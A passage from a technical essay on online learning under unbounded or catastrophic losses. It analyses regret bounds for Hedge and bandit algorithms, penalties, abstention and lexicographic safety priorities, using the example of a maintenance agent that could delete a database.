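The fluctuation is 4/(4 + κ), which is at least 1 − κ. This completes the proof.

With κ = 0.1, each loss is 40 times everything that came before it, so past experience doesn't help the learner. The losses in the first four rounds are 40, 1,640, 67,240 and 2,756,840 dollars, and after each one the learner's regret is at least 46% of the volume. With ten actions, the adversary can spare only the action the learner is least likely to choose, and the same calculation shows that regret is at least 85% of the volume.

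No real company could play this game for long, because the ninth loss would be about 319 trillion dollars, more than the world economy produces in a year. The proof is still relevant to shorter runs because it applies to one round at a time. Whenever a new record loss is much larger than the previous volume, an adversary can make the regret at that point close to half of everything at stake, however well the learner did before.

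V'yugin also has a positive result. Suppose the fluctuation in round t never exceeds γ(t), a function that shrinks to zero and that the learner knows in advance. His algorithm subtracts a random amount from each action's total loss so far and takes the action with the smallest result. The random amounts are proportional to $\sqrt{\gamma(t)}\,v_{t-1}$, so they keep up with the scale of the game. For losses that are never negative, the expected regret is at most about

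$$2\sqrt{2(1+\ln N)}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\gamma(t)}\,(v_t - v_{t-1}).$$

The increments $v_t - v_{t-1}$ add up to at most the volume, and the factors $\sqrt{\gamma(t)}$ shrink, so regret as a share of the volume goes to zero if the volume grows without limit. The losses may also grow without limit, for instance like any power of t, as long as the volume grows like a higher power.

However, this condition is demanding. For ten actions, if no fluctuation exceeds a constant γ, the regret bound is about $5.1\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the volume. With γ = 1%, the bound is 51% of the volume. For the bound to fall below 1% of the volume, no round may contribute more than about four millionths of the volume, so a million-dollar loss could occur only once the volume had reached 264 billion dollars.

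The company would also have to supply γ(t), which limits future losses relative to past ones and is no easier to know than M. V'yugin leaves open whether any algorithm can succeed without being given γ(t) when the fluctuations go to zero. He offers a partial answer, an algorithm that works through a list of candidate functions, but one of them must still be large enough.

### Limiting the average square

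A company that can't name its worst loss may still believe that extreme losses are rare. Moulin and colleagues express this through the second moment, the expected square of a loss. They assume that in every round, given everything that has happened so far, each action's loss satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_t(i)^2\right] \leq \theta.$$

Single losses may be arbitrarily large. With full information, their algorithm guarantees a regret of order

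$$\sqrt{\theta T\ln N}$$

without knowing θ, where they measure regret against the action with the lowest expected total loss. The square root of θ takes the place of M. When all losses are at most M, θ is at most M², and the formula becomes the standard bound.

Earlier range-adaptive algorithms do not achieve this, because their additive term can outgrow the rest of the bound. For example, a loss that equals $\sqrt{n}$ with probability $1/n$ and is otherwise zero has an expected square of 1 for every $n$, but the largest of $n$ independent draws averages at least $\sqrt{n}/2$. A run of $T$ rounds with $N$ actions involves $NT$ draws, so with $n = NT$ the additive term can reach $\sqrt{NT}/2$. This is about the same size as $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for ten actions and six times as large for a thousand.

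A better proof would not remove the problem. Moulin and colleagues sketch an example in which one action costs nothing and the others cost at least a dollar per round, plus rare spikes. If an exponential-weights algorithm lowers its learning rate to 1/H because the largest loss is H, it needs on the order of H rounds to act on a one-dollar difference. Over a run of at least H rounds, its regret is at least 0.29H. Most of this regret comes from responding slowly to routine losses, as Hedge does when tuned for a catastrophe.

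Their remedy is to ignore extreme observations. Let r be the difference between the learner's expected loss and one action's loss in some round. If |r| is above 1/η, where η is that action's own learning rate, the algorithm replaces it by zero in the update. The cost of doing so is

$$|r| = \frac{r^2}{|r|} < \eta r^2,$$

so the proof can charge it to the sum of squares, whose expectation θ controls, and the largest loss no longer appears as a separate term.

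This is a strange way for a safety-critical agent to behave. Suppose that one of ten equally likely procedures deletes the database in the first of a million rounds and the other nine cost nothing. In one version of the algorithm, the difference is 900,000 dollars for the procedure that deletes the database, against a threshold of about 224,000, and 100,000 for each of the others, against a threshold of about 75,000. The algorithm therefore discards all ten differences and gives every procedure a probability of 10% again in the next round. The bound on regret still holds because failing to learn from one catastrophe adds little to the regret if catastrophes are as rare as the company assumes.

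Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, extend the result to losses whose expected square may be infinite. They assume only that $\mathbb{E}[|\ell_t(i)|^q] \leq \theta$ for some q above 1 and at most 2. Ignoring constants, the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee is then

$$(\theta T)^{1/q}\,(\ln N)^{1-1/q}.$$

They prove a lower bound of this order for every learner and give an algorithm that matches it without needing q or θ as inputs. At q = 2, this is Moulin and colleagues' rate. Heavier tails make learning slower. Cutting the average regret by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many rounds when q = 2, but 1,000 times as many when q = 1.5. They also show that for q below 2, the regret of Moulin and colleagues' algorithms is larger by a factor that grows as a power of N. These algorithms leave a rare spike in the loss out of the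 update, but the spike still inflates the scale they use to set their learning rates, so they react too weakly to later losses.

The lower bound uses a case where one action never has a loss, but the learner doesn't know which. In every round, each of the other actions loses a large amount B with a small probability, independently of the others. The learner can rule out an action once it has a loss, but learns very little from a round without one. If the probability is at most 1/8 and the run is long enough for such losses to appear, the regret is at least B ln N/128.

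For the maintenance agent this gives only 18,000 dollars, but a direct calculation gives an average of 1.93 catastrophes, the same as when an adversary eliminates procedures one at a time. If each of the nine faulty procedures fails once in a million rounds, chance produces that many catastrophes over about 2.8 million rounds, without an adversary.

Shibukawa and Ito report that, with bandit feedback, the best possible rate grows with a power of N instead of the logarithm of N, and that an algorithm must know θ and q to achieve this rate unless further assumptions hold.

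### How rare is rare enough?

We can now ask how unlikely a catastrophe must be before the guarantee looks like the one for routine losses. If a procedure costs at most one dollar in an ordinary round and M dollars with probability p, then θ is at most about

$$1 + pM^2.$$

The second term is smaller than the first only if p is below 1/M². For M = 1,000,000, that means less than one chance in a trillion per round.

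A catastrophe adds pM to the average loss but pM² to the average squared loss. If the chance of a deletion is one in a billion, deletions cost the company an average of a tenth of a cent per job, which it would barely notice. But they multiply both θ and the number of rounds required by about a thousand.

| Chance of a catastrophe per round | Average cost per round | θ | Rounds until the bound is one cent per round | Time at one decision per second |
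|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1,000 dollars | 1 billion | 23 trillion | 730,000 years |
| One in a million | 1 dollar | 1 million | 23 billion | 730 years |
| One in a billion | 0.1 cents | 1,001 | 23 million | 267 days |
| One in a trillion | 0.0001 cents | 2 | 46,000 | 13 hours |
| None | 0 | 1 | 23,000 | 6.4 hours |

*Ten actions, full information and M = 1,000,000. The rounds come from $\sqrt{\theta T\ln N}$ with constants omitted.*

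In the last two rows, the guarantee becomes useful within a day. To rely on the row for one in a trillion, the company has to know that the chance really is that small. Suppose it tries to find out by running the procedures and counting deletions. If the chance is p in every round, independently, then n rounds pass without a catastrophe with probability $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a chance of p or more with 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%, which requires

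$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For p = 10⁻¹², that is 3 trillion clean rounds, or about 95,000 years at one decision per second. Hedge's worst-case bound falls to one dollar per round after 36,500 years, so testing the assumption that would shorten that wait takes longer than the wait itself.

Even a clean record of that length would be evidence only about the conditions in which it was collected. The moment condition has to hold in every round given the past, so a software update that raises the chance of a deletion from one in a trillion to one in a million violates it immediately. The new θ is 500,000 times the old one. On average, a million rounds would then pass before a deletion gave the company direct evidence of the change.

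### Unlimited losses with a safe way out

Moment conditions restrict how often extreme losses occur. Liaw and Plaut allow unlimited losses but give the learner a safe option. In each round, the learner sees an input, a list of n numbers describing the current job, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing means carrying out the job with a routine the learner already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner has bandit feedback, so it learns nothing by abstaining. Its regret compares it with the better choice for each input, a stricter standard than a single fixed action.

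Some assumption about the outcomes is necessary. In Liaw and Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action brings an unlimited gain and another an unlimited loss, and nothing distinguishes them in advance, so the learner can only guess. Liaw and Plaut therefore assume that similar inputs lead to similar outcomes. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the rewards for committing differ by at most Ld, for some constant L. The origin represents the most familiar kind of job, and distance from it measures how unfamiliar a job is. They also assume that committing earns a positive reward at the origin.

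Their first impossibility theorem concerns learners that begin by trying things out. Suppose the inputs come from a distribution so spread out that the expected distance from the origin is infinite, and committing earns 1 − L‖x‖ at input x. Abstaining earns 0, so a learner that commits in the first round has an expected regret of at least

$$L\,\mathbb{E}\|x\| - 1 = \infty.$$

Standard bandit algorithms often start by taking every action once, so the theorem applies to them. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before the first attempt doesn't help, and neither does trying it with a constant probability. The learner has to consider how unfamiliar the job is.

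The second theorem shows that even a cautious learner cannot always keep its regret from growing in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, and a fair coin toss decides whether committing always earns 1 or always earns 1 − LT. Both payoffs satisfy the smoothness assumption, and the learner can tell them apart only by committing. If it ever commits, it has an even chance of losing LT − 1 in that round, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. If it never commits, it has an even chance of missing a total reward of T, so its expected regret is at least T/2.

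With L = 1 and a million rounds, the agent must either risk losing a million dollars in a single attempt or risk missing a million dollars in small gains. No amount of experience helps, because the agent's first relevant experience may be the catastrophic loss.

For inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut do obtain sublinear regret. Their algorithm always abstains if the input is further than about ln T from the origin. It divides the region within that distance into small cubes and commits in each cube until the average reward there, plus a margin for error, is negative. From then on it abstains in that cube. The regret has order

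$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\Pr\left(\|x\| \geq \ln T\right),$$

where σ measures the noise in the observed rewards. The second term is the cost of abstaining on unfamiliar jobs. It is sublinear because ln T eventually exceeds almost every distance that a fixed distribution produces.

The first term relies on smoothness, which again limits losses. Within a distance of ln T from the origin, committing can lose at most about L ln T, because the reward is positive at the origin and falls at a rate of at most L. For a million rounds, this limit is about 14L. The agent never commits where a larger loss is possible, so it never has to find out how large losses are further out.

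For the maintenance agent, L would have to be huge. Two cleanup commands may differ by only one character in a file path, yet one clears a temporary folder and the other the customer database. If the descriptions of two such jobs are 0.01 apart and their outcomes differ by a million dollars, L is at least 100 million, and the limit on losses inside the trusted region is about 1.4 billion dollars. Smoothness is more plausible for a robot arm that pushes slightly harder than usual. Even then, the algorithm must be given L in advance, and its average regret falls slowly if the inputs have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, cutting the leading term's per-round average tenfold takes about a trillion times as many rounds, even ignoring logarithms.

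The trusted region also grows with the planned length of the run, so an agent with a longer run ahead will attempt jobs it would otherwise refuse. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T, since any given loss becomes tolerable in a long enough run. They suggest instead modelling catastrophes as states the agent can never leave.

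## Can rescaling, capping or a large penalty rescue the guarantee?

The agent learns from whatever numbers the company gives it, and these don't have to be the actual dollar losses. The company could divide every loss by a million, take logarithms, or count a deleted database as a loss of 100 dollars or a billion. Each choice changes the loss range and therefore the regret bound. But a bound on the new numbers only helps if it still limits the dollar losses or the catastrophes that the company cares about.

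### New units and new scales

Dividing every loss by M only changes the units. Hedge's tuned learning rate becomes a million times larger to compensate, so the agent makes the same choices as before. An average regret of 0.001 per job on the new scale is still 1,000 dollars.

Moving the zero point can even weaken a guarantee. Suppose a job can gain or lose up to M dollars, and the company maps the range from −M to M onto the range from 0 to 1. An action that never gains or loses anything then has a loss of one half in every round. First-order bounds are small only when the best action loses little, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that this mapping turns their first-order bound into one of order $M\sqrt{T\ln N}$. For ten actions and a million rounds, the bound on regret against the do-nothing action is about 3,000M, compared with about 9M for the prod algorithm, which doesn't need the mapping.

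A logarithm does change the agent's behaviour. If the company replaces each loss ℓ by $\log_{10}(1+\ell)$, a catastrophe counts as 6 and a one-dollar error as 0.3, so the loss range falls from a million to 6. Hedge's bound for ten actions and a million rounds is then an average of 0.006 per round. But it's a bound on a different objective, which can reverse the order of two actions:

| Total over 1,000 rounds | Action A: one dollar every round | Action B: one catastrophe, otherwise nothing |
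|---|---|---|
| In dollars | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| In logarithms | 301 | 6 |

Action A's total loss is a thousandth of that of B, the action that deletes the database, but B looks fifty times better to the agent, which learns from the logarithms of the losses. If both loss patterns repeat for a million rounds and these are the only two actions, Hedge's guarantee on the logarithms implies that the agent takes B in at least 96% of rounds on average. An agent that learned better from the logarithms would favour B even more.

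On the logarithmic scale, twenty one-dollar errors outweigh one catastrophe. On a square-root scale, it takes just over a thousand. Any compression that shrinks a catastrophe relative to a routine error also sets how many routine errors outweigh one catastrophe, usually without anyone having chosen that number.

### What a charge of z guarantees

The company can instead choose explicitly how much a catastrophe counts relative to routine losses. Suppose it assigns a loss of z to every catastrophe, regardless of the actual loss, and leaves routine losses unchanged. This caps the loss if z is below M and adds a penalty if z is above M. The loss range is now z, so Hedge's regret on the assigned losses is at most $z\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$.

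To turn this into a statement about catastrophes, let K be the agent's expected number of catastrophes and $K_i$ the number that action i would have caused. The agent's charged loss is at least zK, because routine losses are never negative. The charged loss of action i is at most $zK_i + T$, because its routine losses add up to at most T. Combining these with the regret bound gives

$$zK \leq zK_i + T + z\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}},$$

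and dividing by z gives

$$K - K_i \leq \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}} + \frac{T}{z}.$$

This bound holds against every action, including the one with the fewest catastrophes. For ten actions, a million rounds and a penalty of 100, its two terms are about 1,073 and 10,000.

The square-root term doesn't depend on z because Hedge's tuned learning rate is inversely proportional to the loss range. In a run of this length, one catastrophe reduces a procedure's weight by 0.4%, whether the penalty is 100 or a billion. A larger penalty only makes the agent less sensitive to routine losses.

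The term T/z appears because the bound concerns total loss, so routine savings can offset catastrophes. If each catastrophe is charged at 100, an agent that saves a dollar on each of a million jobs can have 10,000 catastrophes and break even on the charged scale, even though the company would have lost 10 billion dollars.

If one procedure is flawless, a first-order bound gives a smaller limit on catastrophes. With the learning rate tuned for a comparator that costs up to a dollar per job, the same steps give at most

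$$\frac{T}{z} + \sqrt{\frac{2T\ln N}{z}} + \ln N$$

catastrophes. The table compares both bounds, and shows how much more the agent may lose on routine errors than the flawless procedure does.

| Charge z | Catastrophes, standard bound | Catastrophes, first-order bound | Extra routine loss per job, standard bound | Extra routine loss per job, first-order bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,073 | 10,217 | 0.11 dollars | 0.02 dollars |
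| 10,000 | 1,173 | 124 | No information | 0.24 dollars |
| 1,000,000 | 1,074 | 5.4 | No information | No information |
| 100,000,000 | 1,073 | 2.5 | No information | No information |

*Ten actions, a million rounds and one flawless procedure. "No information" means that the bound exceeds one dollar, the largest routine loss possible in a round.*

Large penalties look much better under the first-order bound, but no penalty brings its limit on the number of catastrophes below ln N, or 2.3. At that point the bound no longer limits routine losses.

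Could a better algorithm remove the T/z term? Suppose procedure A always costs a dollar and is flawless, while B costs nothing in an ordinary round but deletes the database with a chance of 1 in 2z, independently each time. On the charged scale, B costs 50 cents per job on average, so each use of A adds 50 cents to the regret. A learner with an expected regret of at most r can therefore use A at most 2r times on average, and it must expect at least

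$$\frac{T-2r}{2z}$$

catastrophes. With z = 100 and a regret that is small compared with a million, that is nearly 5,000. If B's chance of a catastrophe is closer to 1 in z, the number approaches T/z. This holds for every algorithm with low regret on the charged losses, because the charge itself makes B the better action.

The square-root term is also nearly unavoidable if even the best procedure may fail about half the time. The coin-toss argument shows that for any learner, there is some sequence of a million rounds on which it has at least about 770 more catastrophes than the best procedure. If one of the ten procedures never fails, that minimum falls to 1.93.

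### A charge that outweighs everything else

A company might want the agent to avoid a catastrophe whatever it costs in routine errors. The hardest comparison is between a flawless procedure that costs a dollar every time and a procedure that causes a single catastrophe and otherwise costs nothing. Their charged totals are T and z, so the flawless one wins only if

$$z > T.$$

This is also sufficient, because one extra catastrophe then adds more than T to an action's total, while the routine losses of two actions differ by at most T.

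The true cost of a deleted database doesn't meet this condition in a long run. Over ten million jobs, a procedure that saves a dollar per job but deletes the database nine times, at a million dollars per deletion, costs the company a million dollars less than one that never deletes it. A company that only counts dollars should prefer the procedure with the deletions, but one that puts avoiding catastrophes first has to set the penalty for each deletion above ten million dollars and raise it whenever it extends the run.

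A charge above T makes Hedge's bound larger than

$$T\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For a million rounds and ten actions, the bound is more than a billion dollars. The routine losses can't total more than a million, so the bound doesn't constrain them.

A different algorithm wouldn't help as long as the guarantee is a single worst-case limit on the charged total. Every learner's worst-case regret is at least 1.93 times the charge for one catastrophe, so if that charge is above T, the regret exceeds 1.93T, which is more than all the routine losses combined. This doesn't mean that every algorithm must neglect routine losses. A guarantee could limit catastrophes and routine losses separately, as under a rule of strict priority.

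In a related problem, the learner must satisfy a constraint over the long run while keeping its losses low. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, examine gradient descent with a fixed penalty weight δ on violations. Suppose the learner picks a number x, loses x dollars and should keep x at or above 1. Below 1, lowering x by one unit saves a dollar and adds δ dollars to the penalty. If δ is less than 1, a learner that starts below 1 keeps lowering x and violates the constraint in every round. A larger δ fails in the same way when the loss is steeper. They conclude that for any fixed weight, there is a problem where either the regret or the total violation grows in proportion to T.

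Their remedy is to increase the weight as violations accumulate, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and total violation of order $T^{3/4}$. Another version has zero total violation and regret of order $T^{3/4}$. However, the total can understate the violations, because rounds with room to spare cancel earlier ones. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) distinguishes this sum from a stricter one that counts only the violations. Only the stricter sum makes sense for a deleted database, because extra care on later jobs doesn't bring the records back.

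Later algorithms do better, even when an adversary chooses the constraints. According to *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025), Sinha and Vaze achieved regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and violation of the same order up to logarithmic factors. The same paper credits Mannor and colleagues with proving that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation sublinear if the comparator only has to satisfy the constraint over the run as a whole. If each catastrophe counts as one unit of violation, a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ allows about a thousand catastrophes in a million rounds, ignoring constants. An adaptive weight removes the need to choose z in advance, but the number of catastrophes can still grow with the length of the run.

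### A cap combined with harmless tests

A cap works much better if the agent can test an action before using it. One bandit model gives each action a reward between 0 and 1 and a probability C of causing a catastrophe in that round. The net payoff is

$$R_t(i) - \frac{C_t(i)}{\tau},$$

where τ is the risk tolerance. With τ at 10⁻²⁰, one certain catastrophe cancels the rewards of 10²⁰ perfect rounds. The usual bound for Exp3 would contain the factor 10²⁰.

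In each round the learner picks an action, then randomly tests or deploys it, using a probability it has chosen. Testing reveals the action's reward and risk without earning anything or harming anyone, while deploying it earns the net payoff but reveals nothing. The regret compares the payoffs from deployments with what the best fixed action would have earned in every round, so the learner forgoes a possible reward each time it tests.

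The learner runs Exp3 on capped payoffs, in which the risk charge C/τ never exceeds z. The ideal probability of testing an action is

$$\min\left(\frac{C_t(i)}{z\tau},\,1\right).$$

The cap has an effect only when the true risk charge is above z, and in those rounds the learner always tests instead of deploying. The capped payoff is therefore correct in every round in which the learner might deploy.

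The learner doesn't know the ideal probability, but the model gives it an estimate that is never too low and whose total over the run is at most a constant factor too high. It also tests every action it picks with at least some minimum probability β. Ignoring constants and the number of actions, its regret then has three parts:

$$\frac{z\sqrt{T}}{\beta} + \frac{T}{z} + \beta T.$$

The first part is the regret added by learning from tests alone. Exp3 divides each observed payoff by the probability of the test, which widens the range from about z to about z/β. The last part comes from the minimum rate of testing.

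The middle part comes from testing risky actions, and it depends on the assumption that some action never carries any risk. That action's total payoff is at least zero, so if the learner does nearly as well on the capped payoffs, its risk charges can't add up to much more than its total reward, which is at most T. Each ideal test probability is the corresponding charge divided by z, so these probabilities add up to roughly T/z at most. Here T/z is a count of harmless tests, not of catastrophes as in the earlier inequality.

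Setting $z = T^{1/6}$ and $\beta = T^{-1/6}$ makes each part $T^{5/6}$. With high probability, the regret and the number of tests are both of this order, and neither bound depends on τ. The learner is also very safe, since its expected number of catastrophes is at most τ times the sum of T and its regret on the capped payoffs. This limit is about 10⁻¹⁴ for a million rounds and τ = 10⁻²⁰.

However, the guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. With ten actions and a million rounds, the learning part of the regret bound alone is about 1.4 million, using the proof's constants. An agent that tested every job and never deployed anything would have a regret of at most one million and no catastrophes. The bound can't improve on that strategy before about six million rounds. After that, cutting the average regret by a factor of ten takes roughly a million times as many rounds.

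The cap achieves this only because the model assumes very precise estimates of risk. With a million rounds, z is 10, so the estimates must distinguish a risk of 10⁻¹⁹, which requires a test every time, from a risk of 10⁻²¹, which requires tests only at the minimum rate of 10%. If the company can't rule out a risk of one in a billion for any procedure, a cautious estimate requires a test every time, and the agent never does any work. If an estimate is far too low, the agent deploys a dangerous procedure in up to 90% of the rounds in which it picks that procedure.

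A test must also reveal the probability of a catastrophe, but an ordinary trial shows only whether one happened. Confirming a probability below 10⁻²⁰ from such trials alone would take about 3 × 10²⁰ of them, all without a catastrophe. Simulations or human reviewers might provide estimates, but someone would have to show that these are accurate for probabilities this small.

The other two assumptions are more realistic for some agents than for others. The maintenance agent can refuse a job, which probably deletes nothing, but a self-driving car at full speed has no equally safe way of doing nothing. Testing may be harmless on a copy of the database, but it would not be on the real one, because the learner tests most often when the risk is highest.

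### Finite penalties that do work

Engineers who train robots often add a large penalty for failure to an ordinary reward, and good theory supports this. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions change the state of its surroundings, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. A discount factor γ below 1 usually makes later rewards count for less.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies systems in which the current state and action fully determine the next state. In these systems, failure can become unavoidable before it happens, as when a robot has just driven off a shelf. If failure always follows within some fixed time of becoming unavoidable, a finite penalty is enough to make every optimal policy avoid failure whenever it can. These policies are also the best of all safe policies, and raising the penalty further doesn't change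 this.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simple formula. Suppose rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and failure follows within h steps once it has become unavoidable. After failing, the agent pays C in every later step. An unsafe action can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for h steps before the payments start, while a safe one can earn at least $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action is better whenever

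$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{h}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and failure at most 10 steps away (h = 10), a penalty of 0.11 per step is enough. A penalty this small works because an agent that fails collects no further rewards and is penalized at every step afterwards. If failure can take 1,000 steps, the penalty must be about 23,000, because discounting shrinks a penalty that far away to almost nothing.

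Why do these penalties not have to exceed T? Discounting limits how much the agent can gain from an unsafe choice, even if it runs forever. Without discounting, the condition returns. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state, and derive a sufficient penalty of

$$(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}.$$

Here D is the longest expected time any policy takes to reach an end. C now stands for controllability instead of a charge, and is roughly the smallest difference that changing the policy makes to the chance of ending safely. For a task of up to T steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and no randomness, D is T and C is 1, so any penalty above T is enough. If changing the policy alters the chance of a safe end by only one in a million, the formula gives a penalty a million times larger.

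Optimisation theory explains both cases. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that, for a concave objective and a convex constraint, a finite penalty gives exactly the constrained solution if its weight exceeds the constraint's dual variable. This variable, also called the shadow price, measures how much the objective would improve if the constraint were relaxed slightly. With a weight above it, any violation adds more to the penalty than it gains in the objective. In the repeated game, one extra catastrophe can reduce other losses by at most T, so a penalty above T works for the same reason. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the idea to training policies.

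Whether a finite penalty weight is enough also depends on the penalty's shape. *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties, such as the square of the violation, generally give the exact solution only as their weight goes to infinity. A finite weight can give the exact solution only if the penalty has a kink where violations begin. Large weights also make training noisier and can make the agent too cautious.

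These results show that a finite penalty can make safety come first. But they describe the optimal policy, while a regret bound also counts the failures that happen as the agent learns it. Massiani and colleagues say that they study the optimal controller, not safe learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that computing their penalty exactly requires knowing how the environment behaves. Their practical method estimates the penalty during training and, in an environment with randomness, raises it when the agent enters an unsafe state by accident. If the unsafe state is a deleted database, the agent would have to delete databases during training to learn how large the penalty should be.

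A penalty is also a poor way to permit a small amount of risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy within the permitted risk takes the unsafe action 10% of the time. The agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At 10, every probability of taking the action gives the same total, so the agent has no reason to choose 10%. This matters if none of the maintenance agent's procedures is completely safe.

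*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies randomised policies that earn a bonus for spreading their choices over many actions. Such a policy gives every action a positive probability, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. However, a high enough penalty can reduce the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level, and beyond some finite penalty the policy's most likely action is always safe.

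Hedge also gives every action a positive probability, but it can't use either remedy. A larger bonus for randomness weakens the effect of a given penalty, and Hedge's tuning acts like a bonus that grows in proportion to the penalty. The probability of repeating a catastrophic action therefore stays the same however large the penalty is. The company could keep the learning rate fixed, but then an adversary could exploit the agent's strong reactions, as in the ten-round cycles. Always taking the most likely action isn't safe either, because it makes the agent predictable.

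A penalty can prevent even the first catastrophe if the agent can predict it. Thomas and colleagues extend their result to an agent that has a model of its environment. For each action, the model lists possible next states, and the agent assumes the worst of them. If the list always contains the true next state, and some action looks good enough even under this assumption, the agent's choice is safe. For the maintenance agent, such a model might list every file that a command could affect. The penalty then applies to predicted deletions, so the agent doesn't need to experience a real one. Their practical algorithm instead averages over several learned models, because assuming the worst made the agent too cautious and hampered exploration. The algorithm reduced safety violations in simulated robot tasks, but the theorem doesn't cover this averaging.

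## What if avoiding a catastrophe has absolute priority?

A company that doesn't want routine savings to justify a deleted database, however large they are, can stop putting a price on deletions. It then compares two runs by their numbers of catastrophes, and looks at routine losses only if those numbers are equal. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic, because dictionaries order words in the same way: the second letter matters only if the first letters match. If K is the number of catastrophes in a run and L is the total routine loss, a run with (K, L) is better than one with (K′, L′) when

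$$K < K', \qquad \text{or} \qquad K = K' \ \text{and}\ L < L'.$$

A run with a million dollars of routine errors and no catastrophe therefore beats a run with one catastrophe and no other losses.

### Why a single number can't express the rule

A penalty above T for each catastrophe produces the same ranking in a run of length T, but no fixed penalty works for every length. A score such as $K + L/(1+L)$ ranks runs of any length correctly because its second term never reaches 1. But regret bounds require a loss that adds up over the rounds, and this one doesn't, because the first dollar of routine loss adds 0.5 to the score and the thousandth adds only about a millionth.

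Before a run, the company can only compare risks, and no formula that gives each procedure a real-number score can rank them correctly. Suppose a score f(p, ℓ) ranked procedures first by their chance p of a catastrophe and then by their expected routine loss ℓ, between 0 and 1. This ranking is called a lexicographic order. Each p would have a gap between f(p, 0) and f(p, 1), and gaps for different values of p couldn't overlap, because a lower risk always ranks higher. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so there would be at least as many fractions as values of p. But we can number all the fractions one after another, and we can't do this with all the real numbers between 0 and 1. Gerard Debreu gave a counterexample of this kind in 1954. Rizza (2015) shows that utility functions for the lexicographic order exist in number systems larger than the real numbers.

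Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out strict priority through its continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the axiom for three prospects ranked from best to worst, and requires that some mixture of the best and the worst be exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the three prospects are a free job, a job that costs one dollar, and a deleted database. There must then be some chance of deletion at which the free job is exactly as good as the one-dollar job. For a company that counts only dollars and would lose $1 million if the database were deleted, that chance is one in a million. A company that gives avoiding deletion strict priority violates the axiom, because it would rather pay the dollar than accept any chance of deletion above zero.

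Shakerinava and colleagues describe a theorem that Melvin Hausner proved in 1954. If we drop the continuity axiom, the other axioms still let us compare prospects by expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers that we compare in order. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a prospect worse than every safe one. They prove that two numbers are then enough: the probability of staying safe and the expected utility if nothing unsafe happens.

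### Removing every procedure that fails

Strict priority works best if at least one action never causes the catastrophe. The maintenance agent can then run Hedge on routine losses alone and permanently remove any procedure that it sees delete the database.

The usual weight argument covers this algorithm with one change. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the agent gives, in round t, to procedures that cause a catastrophe in that round. Removing them takes away a share $q_t$ of the total weight, and the remaining weight shrinks according to routine losses as before. Let $\bar\ell_t$ be the expected routine loss, counting a round with a catastrophe as zero. Since $\ln(1-q_t) \leq -q_t$, we get

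$$\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} \leq -q_t - \eta\bar\ell_t + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

The agent never removes the flawless comparator, so the lower limit on the total weight still holds. With $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, combining the two limits gives

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t + \left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\ell_t - L^*\right) \leq \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

The first sum is the expected number of catastrophes, and the bracket is the routine regret. The cost of a catastrophe, M, doesn't appear anywhere. For ten procedures and a million rounds, routine regret is at most 1,073 dollars, or about a tenth of a cent per round. The bound on average routine regret falls to one cent after about 11,500 rounds, or just over three hours at one decision per second.

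The same inequality limits the expected number of catastrophes to 4.6 minus 0.0043 times the routine regret. This is at most 4.6 if the regret isn't negative. But the regret can be far below zero, because a procedure that hasn't failed yet may have much lower routine losses than the flawless one. There are always at most N − 1 = 9 catastrophes, because each one the agent suffers removes a procedure and the flawless one stays.

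All nine deletions can happen. Suppose the flawless procedure costs a dollar per job and the other nine cost 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 80 cents. After 100,000 rounds, Hedge runs the free one almost every time. If that one then deletes the database, nearly all the probability moves to the 10-cent procedure, which can fail in the next round, and so on up to the 80-cent one. The agent saves almost 100,000 dollars in routine costs and then deletes the database nine times in nine rounds. It follows the company's priority only after a procedure has failed, because until then it has no information about which ones are dangerous.

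The figure of 1,073 dollars holds only under full information. Under bandit feedback, the agent still observes its own catastrophes, so the limit of nine still holds. If the agent runs Exp3 without forced exploration on the routine losses, the same weight argument gives an expected routine regret of at most $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$, or about 6,800 dollars.

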